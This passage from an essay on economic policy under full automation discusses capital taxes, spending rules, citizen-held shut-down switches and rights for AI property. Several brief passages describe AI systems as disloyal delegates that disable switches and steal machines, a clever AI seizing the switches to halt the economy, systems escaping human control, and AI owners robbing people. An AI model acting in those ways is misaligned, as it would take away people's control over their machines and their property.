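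Trammell and Ho also consider an extreme form of control, in which each citizen owns particular machines and can shut them down or destroy them. People could then withhold their machines as striking workers withhold their labour. One person switching off a machine would achieve nothing, but millions doing so together might force a government to negotiate. A disloyal delegate would have to disable the switches before it could steal the machines.

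A hostile state or a clever AI might also be able to take over the switches and use them to stop the whole economy. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the risks are immense and offer the idea mainly to show how far direct control could go. The switches also wouldn't make people save, and anyone who carried out a threat to use them would destroy their own income.

| Arrangement | Makes up for a lack of motive to save? | Limits disloyal delegates? | Reduces unequal returns? |
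|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts that nobody can sell | Partly, unless dividends are reinvested | Hardly | No |
| Public wealth fund | Yes, while politicians keep to a spending rule | Partly, but the state is another delegate | Yes |
| Machines with shut-down switches | No | Yes, if the switches stay secure | No |
| Progressive capital tax | No, but offsets the effect | No | Offsets the effect |
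| Minimum spending rule | No, but slows savers down | No | No |
| Maximum spending rule | Yes | No | No |

### Capital taxes and spending rules

A progressive capital tax can preserve people's share of wealth without requiring them to save. Suppose a group of satisfied owners and a much richer rival both earn 10% a year, but the group spends 4% of its wealth each year and the rival spends nothing. An annual tax of about 4% on only the largest fortunes would make the wealth of both grow at roughly the same rate. If the government put the revenue into accounts for the other owners, their share would rise, as long as they didn't spend it.

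Such a tax would do more economic damage under full automation than it would now. When machines can produce more machines without workers, lower saving permanently reduces the growth rate. Capital would also leave the taxing country faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return.

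Governments could try to agree on a common tax, but a country that refused to join might attract so much capital that it outgrew the rest of the world. It could then threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel have some hope that AI will help governments monitor each other and make credible promises, but they still expect coordination to become harder because the reward for staying out would be so large.

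Some taxes would do less harm but also less good. Taxing land doesn't drive it abroad or reduce the amount of it, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than they earn, which is currently about 5% of global income. In a simple model where output rises in proportion to capital, a flat tax on consumption with the revenue shared equally wouldn't discourage saving. But capital still ends up completely concentrated if large investors earn higher returns.

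Trammell and Patel favor taxing large inheritances heavily and subsidizing small ones. About half of what people leave is money they had saved for their own use and didn't live to spend, so an inheritance tax probably reduces saving by less than other capital taxes do. It would also apply to wealth that satisfied owners had left to grow without a plan. But an owner who lives for centuries, or a company that never dissolves, wouldn't leave an inheritance to tax.

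A minimum spending rule would force everyone, including the most determined savers, to spend some fraction of their wealth each year. It works like a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. Under a 4% minimum, the family with $100 million that wants to spend only $1 million a year would have to spend another $3 million. Its wealth would grow more slowly, but so would its rival's, and the family would no longer fall behind. However, the rule would be wasteful, and rivals could evade it by counting investments such as research as spending.

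A maximum spending rule deals most directly with owners who have no reason to keep their surplus. Trammell and Patel suggest it for people who might otherwise spend the assets they and their heirs will need forever. The limit would have to be a fixed sum, since a limit set as a percentage of wealth would still let losses compound. The rule would stop poor households from spending savings they needed for food or medicine, so governments would first have to make sure everyone had enough capital to live on. Voters who wanted to spend more could also elect a government to lift the limit.

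Governments could instead try to equalise returns by making it easier for small investors to pool their savings or harder for fast-growing companies to stay private. According to Trammell and Patel, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed an extreme version in which the leading AI projects merge into a few large companies that anyone can invest in and that governments regulate like utilities. This would reduce the advantage of large investors without affecting how much anyone saves.

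If governments permanently limited income inequality, the descendants of people who had the most children might eventually own most of the wealth. Once no family could grow much richer than the others, large families would gain a growing share of total wealth. A satisfied couple with one child could therefore lose relative wealth even under policies meant to protect people like them.

### A human monopoly on long-term agency

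Beren Millidge would rather prevent AI from becoming an owner at all. He argues that people must not let AI populations emerge that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. AI could still automate business processes and organise events, but only people could pursue long-term aims of their own. Regulators could help by requiring companies to keep their systems under human control, or at least open to human inspection.

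Millidge's rule that only people can form long-term plans would remove the newcomers, the largest leak in Millidge's account of a growing AI economy. But it wouldn't protect people who want only a pleasant life from those who want to own the galaxy, since only the more ambitious would make such plans. A satisfied person could tell an agent to grow a fund for fifty years, which the rule seems to allow as long as the agent acts only on human instructions. The rule would then depend on the agent staying loyal, as every other form of delegation does.

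Millidge wrote in 2024 that companies had little economic incentive to build independent agents, because customers want tools that do what they are told. That is probably true of agents with their own aims. But an agent that can run a business for a year without help is very useful, and developers now test for that ability. A rule that keeps ownership with people would also be difficult to enforce everywhere, because at least one government hopes to attract companies run by AI.

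Millidge doesn't expect a human monopoly to last. He thinks some capable systems will probably escape human control in the long run, perhaps because criminals or researchers release them, and that people will need trustworthy AI systems to contain them. In his view, regulation should give people enough time to upload their minds and merge with AI so they can take part in the future as equals, though a satisfied person who likes being human might not consider that a success.

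### The case for accepting a smaller share

By contrast, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. If AI systems lack these rights, people can switch them off or take whatever they produce, and each side may do best by attacking first. If both sides can count on keeping what they earn, they can make many small trades, and whichever side attacked would lose all the later ones.

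This gives an AI a reason to keep the peace as long as people have something worth trading. If AI systems eventually do everything better and more cheaply, they lose little by ending trade with people. As described earlier, AI owners would then respect human property only if robbing people would make their own property less secure.

These rights would let AI systems build fortunes of their own. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy of digital minds in which ordinary humans live like retirees. Their investments grow enormously even as their share of total wealth declines. Millidge also sees the appeal of this outcome. He thinks a moderately rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago, because of modern medicine and easier travel.

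Suppose that total wealth grows by 30% a year and people's wealth by 20%. After 50 years, people are about 9,100 times richer. But total wealth has grown almost 500,000-fold, so if people owned everything at the start, they now own less than 2%. Someone who wanted only food, medicine and entertainment would have little reason to object to the smaller share.

Someone who wanted land might have more reason, because if land prices rose in line with total wealth, the same fraction of their fortune would buy only about a fifty-fifth as much land. Even people who had bought land at the start could have trouble paying taxes on it. A plot worth 1% of its owner's other investments at the start would be worth 55% of them by the end. A 1% annual land tax would then take over half a percent of those investments each year, and the bill would keep growing faster than the owner's fortune.

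Accepting a smaller share is also hard to reverse. People who kept a large share could give some of it to AI systems later, but people who had let their share fall below 2% would have to save more or earn higher returns than the AI owners to regain it. They also couldn't easily vote themselves a larger share if the machines running the state no longer depended on them.
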